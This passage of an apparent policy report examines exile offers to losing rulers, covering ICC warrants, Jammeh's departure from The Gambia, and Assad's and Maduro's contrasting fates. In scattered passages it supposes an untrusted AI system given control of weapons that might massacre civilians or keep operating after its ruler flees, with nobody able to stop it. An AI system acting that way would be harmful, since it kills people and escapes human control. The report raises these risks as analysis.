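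The model works only if governments are still free to shelter the leader who won't surrender. If sheltering him would break a treaty and anger powerful allies, so that he doesn't believe any offer, he has to choose between 30 and 15, and he fights on. Gbagbo refused to go when West African diplomats pressed him to. Opposition forces were soon advancing on him, but he held out until they captured him. On Gilligan's account, a leader that close to defeat should have accepted asylum or given himself up.

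Hyeran Jo and Beth Simmons raise a different objection, which Kim quotes. They find it odd to argue that the court is too weak to deter crimes yet frightening enough to keep wars going. The difference between sitting and former leaders largely answers this objection. A court that can catch only people who have given up power can do little about a ruler's present conduct but can seriously threaten his plans for retirement. Krcmaric's argument requires only this, since in his account deterrence also works through the fear of having nowhere to go.

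There is reasonably good evidence that the court deters atrocities. In a 2016 comparison of countries, Jo and Simmons found less violence against civilians, by governments and rebels alike, after the court opened examinations or investigations or issued warrants. McAllister found in 2023 that it deters rebels better than governments. According to Just Security, which reports both studies, other researchers found no reduction in sexual violence. *Justice v. The Terminator*, a recent conference paper by Jo, Simmons and Park, finds that warrants modestly reduce killings by militant groups whose support is already shaky. Its main example is Ntaganda's M23. The warrants for Ntaganda seem to have made a difference only after the United States and the European Union cut aid to Rwanda, M23's main foreign backer, and Rwanda then withdrew its support. Just Security's *Pursuing Truth, Not Peace* is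 more sceptical, arguing that deterrence requires a real likelihood of punishment and that the world's international courts together have very few active cases.

McAllister found weaker effects on governments, which is bad news here because rulers are the people most likely to have an army to hand over to an AI system. But even a weaker deterrent can protect some civilians, so anyone who wants to cancel a warrant to get a desperate ruler to leave peacefully has to consider the civilians other rulers may kill after seeing him escape punishment.

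### Kony at Juba

The ICC issued warrants in 2005 for Joseph Kony, leader of the Lord's Resistance Army (LRA), and four of his commanders. The LRA had fought the Ugandan government for almost two decades and abducted thousands of children. In May 2006 President Yoweri Museveni offered its leaders amnesty in return for peace, and talks opened that summer in Juba, in what is now South Sudan. According to Just Security, a spokesperson for the court ridiculed the offer and said Uganda was "under obligation" to help arrest the wanted men. The rebels repeatedly demanded that the court drop its case, and proposed a traditional justice process that would have spared them prison. In April 2008 Kony did not turn up to sign the final agreement.

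Kony fits Prorok's theory closely. His own government had offered to spare him, so the ICC was the main threat left. *The Narrowing Path*, Kim's working paper on rebel leaders in exile, cites reports that Kony consulted lawyers about the ICC and gave up on the talks when he realised that an amnesty would not protect him from it. These reports are second-hand, but they are unusually direct evidence of what a leader was thinking.

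It doesn't settle the matter. Kony may also have feared that Museveni's soldiers would kill him once he left the bush, and he may never have intended to sign. The court's defenders point out that the warrants came before the talks and may have helped bring them about by making it more awkward for Sudan, his backer, to host him. (Kim wrongly says the court issued them during the negotiations.) If the defenders are right, the warrants helped bring Kony to the talks and may then have kept him from signing.

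The UN Security Council offered one legal way round the problem, since it can suspend an ICC case for twelve months at a time and renew the suspension. But any of the five permanent members can veto a renewal, so a fugitive who relied on a suspension would risk losing its protection every year.

A deal may be easier to reach before the ICC has named anyone, because the mediator has more to bargain with. In Colombia, the ICC had opened only a preliminary examination when the government and the FARC rebels made peace. The two sides agreed to create a special domestic court with very lenient sentences for people who admitted their crimes, and the ICC accepted this and brought no charges, as Just Security recounts. The ICC's involvement had still made the talks harder by ruling out a full amnesty.

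### Gaddafi in 2011

The Security Council referred Libya to the ICC on 26 February 2011, less than two weeks after the uprising began. The judges issued a warrant for Gaddafi on 27 June, Tripoli fell in August, and rebels killed him in October. Krcmaric treats him as the clearest contrast with Amin. Both men faced rebels and their foreign allies advancing on the capital, but only Amin could count on retiring without being prosecuted.

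Many people argued at the time that the court was closing off Gaddafi's way out. Justice in Conflict's *Before you go Supporting Exile for Gaddafi, Beware of What You Assume* (2011), published two weeks before the warrant, notes that supporters of exile and supporters of a trial both wanted him gone and disagreed only about where he should go. It warns both camps against assuming that Libya would be better off once he left.

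Several things count against blaming the warrant for Gaddafi's refusal to leave. On 22 February, four days before the referral, he said on television that he would die a martyr in Libya. That may have been bravado, but he never publicly retreated from it. He also had another reason to distrust offers of exile. Taylor, whom he knew well, had accepted exile in Nigeria in 2003 and was by then on trial in The Hague. And if Prorok is right, a man whose enemies were likely to kill him, as they eventually did, should have cared less about the ICC than about them.

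What Gaddafi would have believed without a warrant probably matters more than the date it was issued. After what happened to Taylor, and with his own record, he could reasonably have expected prosecution anywhere with a working extradition system. If so, withdrawing the warrant would have done little to reassure him, and a leader like him will need a host that can resist pressure for decades. The court's involvement also did some good during the war. A 2016 study by Hillebrecht, cited by Just Security, found significant drops in violence against Libyan civilians after the court's statements, its investigation and its requests for warrants.

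### Rebel leaders choose differently

A rebel faction could also hand its drones, communications or planning to an AI system it doesn't trust, and rebels respond to prosecution differently from presidents. In *The Narrowing Path*, Kim followed 434 rebel leaders and found that 93 of them, about one in five, went into exile at least once after their wars began. Culpable rebels became more likely to flee as their home governments became more bound by international law, whereas culpable presidents have become less likely to flee. A president is usually safe at home while he keeps power, but a rebel never is, so he leaves when international law makes it harder for his government to offer a believable amnesty.

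Since the ICC began work, culpable rebels have tended to go into exile in countries where they are unlikely to be prosecuted. They have reason to, because more than twenty rebel commanders have stood trial abroad over the past two decades under universal jurisdiction, the principle that any country may prosecute the gravest crimes wherever they took place. Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese rebel leader turned politician, went to Belgium, which arrested him in 2008 and sent him to the ICC.

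A mediator can't assume that a rebel leader in exile has given up. Gulbuddin Hekmatyar of Afghanistan directed his fighters from abroad for 22 years. An exile like him with access to AI systems could keep using them from a country with more reliable electricity.

Kim's newer work studies rebels who risk prosecution in the countries that shelter them. In *The Double Bind of International Justice*, a workshop paper covering civil wars from 1946 to 2023, Kim finds that wars tend to end sooner when rebels face prosecution in those countries but can still escape it at home. The rebels also kill more civilians, apparently to strengthen their position before they settle. When they face prosecution in both places, wars last longer and fewer civilians die. In the journal article *Crumbling Safe Havens?*, Kim (2026) finds that governments grant more amnesties for serious crimes as the risk of prosecution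 rises in host countries. So the risk of prosecution abroad can push rebels towards a deal, as long as their own government can offer one.

If that also holds for presidents, a foreign prosecutor could make a safe retirement at home more attractive than exile. But the people who overthrew a president control his home country, so I would not rely on the comparison.

 

### Sitting leaders and a weakened court

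In the past few years the court has pursued more powerful people. It issued warrants for Putin in March 2023 and for Benjamin Netanyahu, then prime minister of Israel, in November 2024. Hungary, still a member at the time, received Netanyahu in April 2025 and announced that it was leaving the court. These cases confirm that it is hard to arrest a serving leader whose country is strong or has strong allies, but they should give little comfort to a ruler who is losing both his army and his allies.

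The ICC is also under pressure from governments. Russia issued arrest warrants for its officials in November 2024, and the United States sanctioned several judges and the chief prosecutor in 2025, according to Just Security. A weaker court should make exile look safer to leaders and, by Krcmaric's reasoning, make atrocities look less risky. Nobody can measure either effect yet, because the sanctions are recent and few leaders flee each year.

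An indictment doesn't always rule out exile. French judges issued a warrant for Assad in 2023, but he still fled to Russia, a powerful country outside the ICC whose own president the court wanted to arrest. Conversely, Krcmaric's results suggest that a culpable leader may feel trapped before any court has named him. A mediator therefore learns more from finding out what the leader expects to happen to him in each place he could go, including The Hague, than from checking whether a warrant exists.

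We can only guess how far these findings apply to AI, as with the earlier research on losing leaders. A leader who has not committed atrocities has one more reason to be cautious about giving an untrusted AI control of weapons. If it massacres civilians, he may become culpable and lose the exile that was still open to him.

A leader also cannot rely on American sanctions on ICC officials to keep him safe. The United States first imposed them in 2020, lifted them in 2021 and brought them back in 2025. The policy reversed twice in five years, and a ruler who goes into exile at 55 may need protection for thirty years.

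## Choosing a host country and the terms of exile

If a leader could survive only abroad, a mediator has to find a country that will take him and that he trusts to keep sheltering him. In *Where Do Ousted Dictators Go?*, Krcmaric and Abel Escribà-Folch use data on every dictator who has gone into exile since 1946 and count 52 host countries. The United States, the United Kingdom, Russia, Argentina and France took in the most, at least five dictators each.

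Dictators from the developing world overwhelmingly chose the country that had once colonised their own. Fleeing dictators were also more likely to go to a country that was nearby or had other links to theirs. They tended to avoid democracies, except for allied major powers, which helps to explain why the United States, Britain and France so often hosted them. A democratic government can't control its judges, and its voters may object to hosting a former dictator, so it makes a poor refuge unless it has its own reasons to protect him.

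### When exile was the usual way out

Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines left in 1986, after a rigged election brought huge crowds onto the streets. The United States, his long-standing ally, flew him to Hawaii to avoid a massive crackdown on the protesters. The same year, French and American diplomats persuaded Jean-Claude Duvalier of Haiti, a former French colony, to give up power in exchange for exile on the French Riviera. By then Idi Amin had been living in Saudi Arabia for several years.

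Marcos, Duvalier and Amin never stood trial for what their governments had done, but some of their hosts protected them better than others. American prosecutors charged Marcos with racketeering in 1988, and Filipino victims sued him in Hawaii. He died in 1989 before either case reached trial. Duvalier went home in 2011 and died three years later while the Haitian courts were still considering charges against him. Amin tried to return to Uganda in 1989 but got only as far as Zaire and had to go back to Saudi Arabia, where he died in 2003 without ever facing a court case. Three cases prove little, but they fit the general pattern that exiled dictators are safer in countries ruled by other dictators. Krcmaric reports that by 2012 fewer than one in ten ousted dictators still went into exile.

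### What to look for in a host

The leader wants a host country that will never hand him over, while his successors want one that will keep him out of their politics. A country may do one well and the other badly.

A neighbouring country is the easiest to reach quickly, but an exile can probably do the most damage from there. Good Authority's *Is exile a dead end* (2026) presents a study by Isabelle DeSisto and Elizabeth Nugent of revolutions between 1900 and 2014. Nearly a third involved at least one challenger who had been in exile. Those revolutions lasted longer and killed more people on average, and exiles living in the same region as their home country added more to the violence than exiles far away. Some of the Sandinista rebels, for example, raided Nicaragua from Costa Rica before they took power in 1979. Most exiles of this kind are opponents of a government rather than former rulers.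 People planning an invasion also presumably choose a base near the border, so distance itself may matter less than the comparison implies. Even so, a mediator has little reason to put an ousted ruler next door if a more distant country will take him.

A powerful host can ignore extradition requests and sanctions. Russia sheltered Askar Akayev of Kyrgyzstan for 16 years after his overthrow in 2005, has sheltered Viktor Yanukovych of Ukraine since 2014, and now shelters Assad. But a new government has no leverage over such a host, which may find the exiled leader useful. Within days of Yanukovych's flight, Russia's ambassador showed the UN Security Council a letter from him asking for Russian troops. DeSisto and Nugent found that revolutions were longer and bloodier when exiles won the support of foreign governments.

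A host on good terms with the new government would watch the exile more closely, but would also find it harder to refuse if that government asked for him back, as Nigeria found with Charles Taylor in 2006.

Exile works only if the leader agrees to leave, so the choice of country must first address his fear of betrayal, and the terms must address his successors' worries. The best host is probably a distant country that would gain nothing by surrendering him or by helping him return to power by force. Few countries fit that description, and many of those that do are dictatorships, where his safety depends on another ruler staying in power.

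### The terms to settle

*The Post-Exile Fate of Leaders* (Kubota, Hidaka and Yukawa, 2022) tracks 91 leaders who went into exile after coups, uprisings and other upheavals between 1970 and 2014. Its data are some evidence of which terms of exile matter most.

Legal status is hard to arrange for the worst rulers because the 1951 Refugee Convention denies refugee status to anyone seriously suspected of war crimes or crimes against humanity. They usually live abroad with the permission of a host government, which can revoke it at any time. About a third of the 91 leaders changed host, which Kubota and colleagues take as a sign that the exile was ill treated or anxious. A careful deal would give the leader a written right of residence with a notice period, and would name a second country that has already agreed to take him if the first host's government falls.

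Assassins killed two of the 91 exiled leaders, Juan José Torres of Bolivia and Anastasio Somoza of Nicaragua. Bodyguards may be one reason so few were killed. Prosecution is a more common threat. About a third of the leaders faced it at home, and 18% received an amnesty.

The deal has to cover the leader's family and closest aides, because he is unlikely to abandon his children to his enemies, and aides who expect prison have a strong reason to stop him from leaving. But the more security chiefs he takes with him, the easier it is for him to plan a return.

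An exiled leader who keeps everything he stole can pay for a comeback, but he may refuse to leave if he has to give it all up. A monthly allowance would give the host a way to punish smaller breaches of the exile terms, which it might never act on if expulsion were its only threat.

His successors will care most about a ban on political activity. Almost half of the 91 leaders Kubota and colleagues studied influenced politics at home from abroad, and a quarter continued to lead their parties. The study counted a leader as influential only if his supporters or the new government responded substantively, for instance by negotiating with him or attempting a coup on his orders, and not if he merely complained to journalists. But bans can work. Zine El Abidine Ben Ali of Tunisia fled to Saudi Arabia in 2011 after France refused to take him. The Saudis barred him from political activity, and he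 rarely appeared in the media from then until his death in 2019. A Tunisian court sentenced him to life in prison in his absence.

Mediators also need to settle whether the leader can go home, since exile is often temporary. Of the 91 leaders, 53 returned, after an average of about six and a half years, more than 70% of them with their home government's permission. More than half of the 53 held public office again, and about ten became head of state again. Many of the 91 were coup victims responsible for few deaths, such as Thailand's prime minister Chatichai Choonhavan, who returned five months after the army removed him in 1991, so a ruler who has massacred civilians would probably have a lower chance of returning.

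### How Jammeh left The Gambia

Yahya Jammeh had ruled The Gambia, a small country almost surrounded by Senegal, for 22 years when he lost the election of 1 December 2016 to Adama Barrow. He first accepted defeat, then refused to step down.

ECOWAS, the bloc of West African states, sent mediators, including the presidents of Liberia, Nigeria and Sierra Leone. On 13 January the African Union announced that it would stop recognising Jammeh as president on 19 January, according to a UN text published by the refugee agency UNHCR. On 19 January Barrow took the oath of office at the Gambian embassy in Senegal, with thousands of Senegalese and Nigerian troops ready to install him. The first troops crossed the border, and Jammeh's army chief said that his soldiers would not fight them. ECOWAS then paused its advance so that the presidents of Guinea and Mauritania could make a last attempt to persuade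 Jammeh to leave. He flew out on 21 January, bound for Equatorial Guinea.

Equatorial Guinea suited Yahya Jammeh as a place of exile. As Krcmaric and Escribà-Folch pointed out in January 2017, it is a dictatorship outside the ICC. It is also about 3,000 kilometres from The Gambia and doesn't belong to ECOWAS.

ECOWAS, the African Union and the United Nations set out the terms the same day in a *Joint Declaration*. They promised to work with the Gambian government to protect the dignity, security and rights of Jammeh, his family, his officials and his supporters, and to prevent the seizure of property "lawfully belonging" to them. They also promised to try to shield any host country from pressure and sanctions. The declaration describes his departure as temporary and allows for his return "at any time of his choosing". Jammeh gave up power in exchange, and ECOWAS halted its military operation.

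The declaration left out important terms. Bloomberg's *West Africa to Ensure Jammeh Keeps Assets, Won't Be Sanctioned* reported that the West African states had pledged not to let anyone prosecute Jammeh, but the text has no such clause. The closest is an undertaking to prevent new laws that would conflict with his security and rights, which would not obviously stop a trial under existing law. The declaration also does not ban him from politics, and it refers to him as a party leader. Almost every promise concerns what the three organisations would try to get the Gambian government to do. According to The Point's *Govt: Jammeh free to return but not free from prosecution*, that government now regards the declaration as an unsigned diplomatic effort that bound nobody and gave no immunity.

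Reed Brody, a lawyer who works with Jammeh's victims, goes further in The Standard's *The Gambia faces reckoning as exiled former president Jammeh vows November return*, saying that the incoming government rejected the declaration and that there is no basis for Jammeh's claim that ECOWAS guaranteed him a safe return. He is right that nobody guaranteed it, but the declaration's wording would have encouraged Jammeh to think otherwise. The vague wording may have made a deal possible within two days, because each side could interpret it to suit its own needs.

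### What followed

A truth commission found that the state had killed between 240 and 250 people under Jammeh, and in 2021 it recommended prosecuting him and 69 others. The government accepted the recommendation but has no extradition agreement with Equatorial Guinea. Parliament created a special prosecutor's office in 2024, and the British lawyer Martin Hackett became its first head in April 2026 (Africanews, *Gambia appoints special prosecutor for Jammeh-era crimes*, 2026). ECOWAS, which had helped negotiate the exit, approved a special tribunal for the same crimes in December 2024. In October 2026 the justice minister was still appealing for money to run it.

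Jammeh's subordinates have fared worse than he has. Foreign courts have convicted several of them, including his former interior minister, Ousman Sonko, in Switzerland. Senegal arrested Sanna Manjang, a former head of Jammeh's death squad, in November 2025 and sent him back to the Gambia. Gambian prosecutors dropped four murder charges against him in July 2026, though they may bring them again, and he is now on trial for desertion. One difficulty is getting evidence from former squad members who may have taken part in the crimes themselves, according to Africanews' *Gambie : Sanna Manjang, ex-chef des "Junglers" de Jammeh, jugé pour désertion* (2026).

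Jammeh has lost some of his property because the terms of his exile protected only what he lawfully owned. In 2022 American authorities won forfeiture of a Maryland mansion, arguing that it was bought with corrupt money. In October 2026 the Gambian commission that compensates his victims received $2,573,414.10 from the sale, according to Associated Press' *Funds from sale of former Gambian ruler's US property to be used* (2026). The same month a youth movement demanded that Barrow explain reports that his government had mishandled other assets Jammeh looted.

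Jammeh has kept influence over his party through WhatsApp calls and has approved changes in its leadership, although its recognised leader now sides with Barrow, according to The Alkamba Times' *Ex-Gambian President Yahya Jammeh Announces Dramatic November 2025 Return from Exile*. In October 2025 he told supporters in a recording that he would be home the following month, but he didn't come. In December ECOWAS leaders said his recordings threatened the peace and broke the conditions of his asylum, according to The Point's *ECOWAS says Jammeh's audio announcements threat to Gambia's peace* (2025). Since the declaration has no such condition, any ban must come from his arrangement with his host, and his host has not expelled him.

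After almost ten years in exile, Jammeh is free, mainly because Equatorial Guinea's ruler, Teodoro Obiang, has not handed him over. Obiang is 84, more than twenty years older than Jammeh.

The Gambia avoided a war, and the state's abuses have declined under Barrow, but these gains are not secure. Barrow promised to stay for only three years but was seeking a third term in the election of 5 December 2026, and the country still has no term limits or new constitution.

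Other mediators should be careful about copying the deal. Jammeh's government killed far fewer people than Assad's or Amin's, probably too few to make him a culpable leader in Krcmaric's sense. He also had almost no chance of winning once his army chief had stood aside. By the earlier arithmetic, a leader with a 5% chance of winning has reason to accept a promise he considers only 10% reliable, and even a vague declaration can be that reliable. If Jammeh had controlled AI systems that could do his soldiers' work, the same declaration might not have persuaded him to leave.

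### The trouble exiles cause at home

Exile can end one conflict but help to start another. Krcmaric and Escribà-Folch (2023), in *I'll Be Back?*, compared how often countries with and without a former ruler living abroad suffered civil conflict, coups and protests. They found that an exiled ruler was linked to more instability at home. Because countries that drive out their rulers are often unstable to begin with, they also compared cases in which a leader escaped abroad with cases in which his enemies killed him. Both groups of countries had been through a violent change of power, but only the first had a former ruler who could still raise money and give orders. Exile was linked to more instability in this comparison too.

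The second test is better but can't rule out every other explanation. A leader who escapes may have had help from loyal units or a foreign patron, and those allies could cause trouble at home whether or not he took part. Rebels who catch and kill a ruler may also have beaten his side more thoroughly.

When a mediator considers exile for a leader, the usual alternative is that he keeps fighting, not that he dies. Suppose a country has a 4% chance each year of a new civil conflict, and an exiled leader doubles it. These figures are invented and rather pessimistic. Over ten years, the chance of a new conflict would rise from about 34% to 57%. If refusing him exile prolonged the present war by two years, exile would still mean less war on average unless a new conflict lasted more than about eight and a half years. This comparison counts only years of fighting and leaves out his victims' claim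 to see him tried.

### AI in exile

An exiled leader has no army, police force or ministry to put under an untrusted AI system, so the main danger discussed in this report mostly ends when he leaves. None of the research on exiles described here deals with AI, so how they might use it abroad is conjecture. AI could help someone like Jammeh write, translate and send far more messages, but that probably wouldn't solve his problem, which is that his party's leader has gone over to Barrow. DeSisto and Nugent conclude that distance still limits what exiles can do, even with social media.

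It would be more serious if he kept access to AI that his forces had already been using. He or an aide could leave with copies of model weights, or with passwords to systems that still control drones or police records. Nobody can prove that he kept no copy, so the new government's engineers should change every password and key on the day he goes, whatever he hands over. Any ban on his taking part in politics should also cover AI systems acting for him.

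Cloned voices would make the ban harder to enforce. ECOWAS condemned Jammeh on the basis of audio recordings. An exile could dismiss a genuine recording as fake, and an enemy could forge one to get him expelled, so a host would need other evidence, such as phone records or testimony from people he had called.

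## Timing the offer: Assad and Maduro

A leader who still expects to win may refuse exile, even with a good host and fair terms. Bashar al-Assad of Syria fled to Russia in December 2024, eleven days after a rebel offensive began. Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela reportedly turned down several offers of exile, including one from Russia, before American forces seized him on 3 January 2026.

### Assad's last eleven days

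*Assad's final hours in Syria* (Nakhoul, Gebeily and colleagues, 2024), a Reuters report based on interviews with 14 people, is the fullest account of Assad's flight. Most of those interviewed, including aides, diplomats and Iranian officials, spoke anonymously, so readers have to take much of the account on trust.

Assad went to Moscow on 28 November, the day after the rebels attacked, and asked Russia to intervene militarily. Russia had helped turn the war in his favour in 2015, but three regional diplomats said the Kremlin refused this time. Its spokesman later said Ukraine was now the priority. Russia did carry out airstrikes in the first days of the offensive, as Daily Sabah's *Syria marks 2 years since offensive that reshaped nation's future* (2026) recounts, but it would do no more to save his government.

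On 2 December Assad met Iran's foreign minister in Damascus. A senior Iranian diplomat said Assad was visibly distressed and admitted that his army was too weak to resist effectively. According to two other Iranian officials, he never asked Iran for troops, because he understood that Israel could use their arrival as a reason to attack them or Iran.

Assad's first choice of refuge was the United Arab Emirates, according to three members of his inner circle, but the Emiratis feared an international backlash if they sheltered a man under sanctions over chemical weapons. Russia was willing to take him, and its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, who was at a conference in Qatar that weekend, asked Turkey and Qatar to use their connections with HTS, the group leading the rebels. Three sources said that the two countries arranged with HTS to let Assad leave, although both officially deny having had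 contacts with the group. Russia also got neighbouring states to agree not to intercept his plane.

Assad told almost nobody that he was leaving. On 7 December he assured about 30 army and security chiefs that Russian help was coming and urged them to hold out. He told his office manager that he was going home, then went to the airport. He asked his media adviser to come to his house and write a speech, but nobody was there when she arrived. *A palace in shock* (Al Mounes and Ketz, 2024) cites five former officials who described a similarly secret departure. The New York Times' *Deception and betrayal* describes palace staff preparing that day for a speech they hoped would end the war peacefully. When his prime minister phoned at 10:30 that night to describe panic in the streets, Assad told him they would see tomorrow.

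Assad's wife and children were already in Moscow. Three aides said he did not warn his brother Maher, who commanded an elite armoured division and escaped by helicopter to Iraq. Two of his cousins tried to drive to Lebanon, and rebels reportedly shot one of them dead, though Reuters could not confirm this. Assad flew to a Russian air base on the coast with his plane's transponder off, then went on to Moscow.

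People who entered Assad's home after he fled found cooked food on the stove and family photo albums. He had also left behind an army he had just told to keep fighting, and the remains of a chemical arsenal that Syria began to destroy only in September 2026, according to UNN's *Russia refused to hand over Bashar al-Assad to Syria* (2026). If a ruler fled like this after giving an AI system control of his forces, the system could keep running with nobody in charge who knew how to stop it.

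Assad's secrecy is understandable, since officers who expected to face the rebels without him had good reason to stop him. But because of it, his exit did little for anyone else. An earlier, open agreement could have included an order to stop fighting and a handover of weapons.

### Assad in Moscow

In *Bashar Assad's lonely Moscow exile*, Perry (2026) describes Assad as living under guard between a penthouse in Moscow's business district and a villa outside the city, with Putin apparently having little use for him. A New York Times investigation cited by Good Authority reported that he eats and shops expensively and plays video games. In contrast, bne IntelliNews' *Russia offered Maduro asylum via Vatican before US capture, sources say* (2026) describes Assad as cut off from outside communication and effectively confined. All three accounts could be true, because guards could take him to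 restaurants and still control whom he talks to.

Syria's new government has repeatedly asked Russia to return Assad. Ahmed al-Sharaa, the HTS leader who became president, reportedly made the request to visiting Russian officials in January 2025, and the Kremlin declined to comment (Meduza, 2025). A Syrian court ordered Assad's arrest that September. In October, Sharaa raised the matter with Putin in Moscow, according to a Syrian official quoted in The New Arab's *Sharaa requested Assad's extradition in Putin meeting* (2025). Lavrov said the same week that Russia had taken Assad in because his life was in danger (The Jerusalem Post, 2025).

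On 11 August 2026 a court in Damascus sentenced Assad to death in his absence for murder, torture and crimes against humanity. France also has a warrant out for him over the 2012 bombing of a press centre in Homs. The death sentence may make him safer. The Syrian human rights lawyer Anwar al-Bunni argues in the Otago Daily Times' *Death sentence for absent Bashar al-Assad* that no country will hand a suspect to a state that intends to execute him. Just Security's *A Sentence in Damascus and An Accused in Moscow* (2026) adds that a death penalty after a trial without the defendant raises serious doubts about fairness, which would give Russia another reason not to hand him over.

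Syria can seek Assad's extradition under a treaty that his own government signed with Russia in 2022 (Washington Examiner, *Syria’s death sentence for Assad puts new strain on revamped relationship*, 2026). It is unclear whether Syria has used it. Jordan News' *Will Russia Respond to Demands to Hand Over Bashar al-Assad?* quotes a Syrian official as saying that his government had formally asked for Assad, but The Jerusalem Post found that by 23 August 2026 Syria had not publicly announced a formal extradition request. An earlier request may have gone through diplomats instead of the prosecutors whom the treaty designates. In October a Russian deputy foreign minister called the asylum "irrevocable".

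That commitment has lasted two years, even though Russia wants things from Syria. Moscow hopes to turn its former bases there into joint training and logistics centres and to settle their status by the end of 2026. In December 2026 Syria's finance minister refused to recognise debts to Russia from the Assad years, which the World Bank put at about $1.2 billion, according to Kommersant's *Власти Сирии отказались признавать долг Асада перед Россией* (2026). Damascus could therefore offer Russia concessions in exchange for Assad, but Russia has not publicly shown interest in such a deal.

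### The offers to Maduro

The American campaign to remove Maduro built up over most of a year. US prosecutors had charged him with narco-terrorism in 2020. In August 2025 the Trump administration raised its reward for information leading to his arrest to $50 million, and soon sent warships and marines to the waters off Venezuela. American forces attacked boats that they said were carrying drugs, and later seized two oil tankers. Several Trump advisers said in Axios' *How the operation to take out Venezuela's Maduro unfolded* that for months the preferred plan was for Maduro to step down voluntarily.

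Trump spoke to Maduro by phone in November. According to a senior White House official, Trump told Maduro he could go "the easy way or the hard way", but Maduro apparently thought the call had gone well. He refused offers of safe passage because he believed he could survive until the next elections, presumably the American midterms of November 2026. This account comes from a Washington Post investigation summarised in NDTV's *Nicolas Maduro Rejected Asylum Offers While US Planned His Capture*. The Post drew on government documents and interviews with nearly 20 officials, and most of the officials who describe the offers in NDTV's summary are unnamed.

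The New York Times, citing American and Venezuelan officials involved in the talks, reported that the administration gave Maduro an ultimatum around 23 December to step down and accept exile in Turkey. He refused, and Trump authorised military action two days later. Turkish Minute's *US senator backs reports Maduro was offered exile in Turkey before raid* quotes Senator Lindsey Graham, speaking beside Trump, as saying that Maduro "could be in Turkey today".

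Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, denied on 7 January that his government had received any such proposal (Turkish Minute, 2026). He had reasons to deny a part in removing a man he used to call "brother". But both accounts could be true if Washington named Turkey without asking it. In that case, Maduro would have had to give up power for refuge in a country that had not agreed to take him.

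On Christmas Eve, the Vatican's secretary of state, Cardinal Pietro Parolin, told the American ambassador to the Holy See that Russia was ready to give Maduro asylum, according to documents the Post obtained. A person familiar with the offer said Maduro could have enjoyed his money and Putin would have guaranteed his security. The Vatican complained that the published parts misrepresented the confidential conversation.

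bne IntelliNews reports that unnamed diplomats gave the Spanish newspaper ABC a somewhat different version. They said that the Russian proposal also covered other senior Venezuelan officials, and that Maduro turned it down because he worried about his circumstances in exile and about losing control of money he held abroad. He demanded complete immunity, financial assurances and a comfortable life in Russia, and did not get them.

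Trump gave the order late on 2 January. About 150 aircraft took part. Helicopters carrying special forces reached Maduro's compound a little over two hours after the order and were back over the sea with him less than two and a half hours later. Cuba said that 32 of its military and police officers died in the attack (Associated Press, *Timeline*, 2026). Maduro pleaded not guilty in New York on 5 January and has been in a Brooklyn jail since. His trial is due to start on 1 June 2027 (Fisher, *Judge sets June 1, 2027 for trial of Nicolás Maduro, wife*, 2026). In October 2026 he answered additional torture charges before the judge in the case, Alvin Hellerstein, who died later that month (PBS News, *Alvin Hellerstein, federal judge who handled cases on Trump, Maduro and 9/11*, 2026).

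### Why one left and the other stayed

Russia backed both Assad and Maduro and was apparently willing to take them in. That made Assad's exit possible, especially after the Emirates turned him away, but it was not enough to make Maduro leave.

Assad had better evidence than Maduro that he was finished. He lost Aleppo within days and Hama on 5 December, and his troops were retreating towards the capital. His strongest ally, which had good reason to want him to survive, had also told him it would not rescue him. Maduro heard of his danger mainly from his enemy, which had a motive to exaggerate it. His soldiers still held the country, and he had already lived under an American indictment for more than five years. He may also have been counting on his Russian air defences, but American officials told the New York Times that parts of them had no link to radar and others were still in storage.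 If his commanders kept that from him, the Americans knew more about his chances than he did.

A leader who dismisses threats from his enemies may believe his own patron, so it could be worth mediators asking the patron to tell him plainly that no help is coming. Russia's offer of asylum to Maduro implied this, but none of these accounts describes Putin telling him so directly.

Assad's position became plainly hopeless over eleven days, while he could still reach an airport. Maduro went through months of pressure without losing any territory, then lost power in one night. He may never have been convinced that he was beaten while he was still free to leave.

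Both men had also survived years of predictions that they would fall. Assad had done so since 2011, and perhaps gave up hope only when Russia refused to intervene. Maduro reportedly expected an election to end the pressure on him, which would have made holding on for a few more months look like a good bet.

But reports disagree about why Maduro refused. The Post reported that he did not believe he had to go, while ABC reported that he was willing to consider it but wanted better terms. A mediator would need to give him stronger evidence of the danger in the first case and firmer guarantees in the second. Maduro's own version is missing, and the people describing his refusal had interests of their own. American officials, who had just seized him, benefited from a story in which he had rejected every peaceful alternative. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the offers "very, very, very generous".

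Another explanation has little to do with timing. Assad had good reason to fear that the rebels would kill him, as Libyan rebels had killed Muammar Gaddafi, while Maduro faced an American court and prison. By the calculation in the first section, a leader who faces something much worse than prison is easier to tempt into exile.

We can't tell from two cases which of these differences mattered most. The cases do show that a willing host is not enough to make a ruler leave, and that a ruler responsible for enormous atrocities will sometimes go. Syria's war killed about half a million people and included more than 300 confirmed chemical attacks, most of which investigators have attributed to Assad's forces. He is therefore an exception to Krcmaric's finding that such leaders have rarely gone into exile since 1998. But his flight also partly supports Krcmaric's reasoning, because the Emirates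 reportedly refused him over the chemical attacks, which left him with a host powerful enough to ignore the outcry.

### Too early or too late

A leader who expects to win will refuse exile. Once he accepts that he has lost, his opponents have little left to gain by letting him go. The earlier figures can show how the two problems fit together. Power is again worth 100 to the leader, and an offer of exile that he thinks is 40% reliable is worth 20. An AI system that would give him a 30% chance of winning if it obeyed is worth 15, because he thinks it is as likely to obey as not. As his prospects worsen, his best choice changes:

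| His chance of winning without AI | His choice if exile is on offer | His choice if it isn't | Months of war that his leaving would save |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Fight on | Fight on | 24 |
| 30% | Fight on | Fight on | 12 |
| 18% | Leave | Fight on | 6 |
| 10% | Leave | Enlist the AI | 3 |
| 2% | Leave | Enlist the AI | Less than 1 |

These figures, including the months, are invented. The leader won't go until his chance of winning falls below 20%, and by then three-quarters of the benefit to everyone else has gone. A more believable promise would make an earlier exit possible. If outsiders could make the promise 80% reliable, exile would be worth 40 to him, and he would leave when his chance was still 30%, saving twelve months of war instead of six.

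Syria was in the last row of the table by 7 December. The rebels had almost nothing to gain from Assad's consent except perhaps avoiding a battle for Damascus, and by letting him go they lost the chance to put him on trial. Russia, which prides itself on protecting its foreign allies, as The Jerusalem Post notes, offered him refuge.

Maduro's consent was losing value too. According to the Post, Washington had begun to favour working with his deputy, Delcy Rodríguez, partly because the CIA had judged in a classified report that his loyalists would run the country better than the opposition. With forces in place and an acceptable successor available, the Americans no longer needed his agreement. They reportedly decided to use force two days after the ultimatum.

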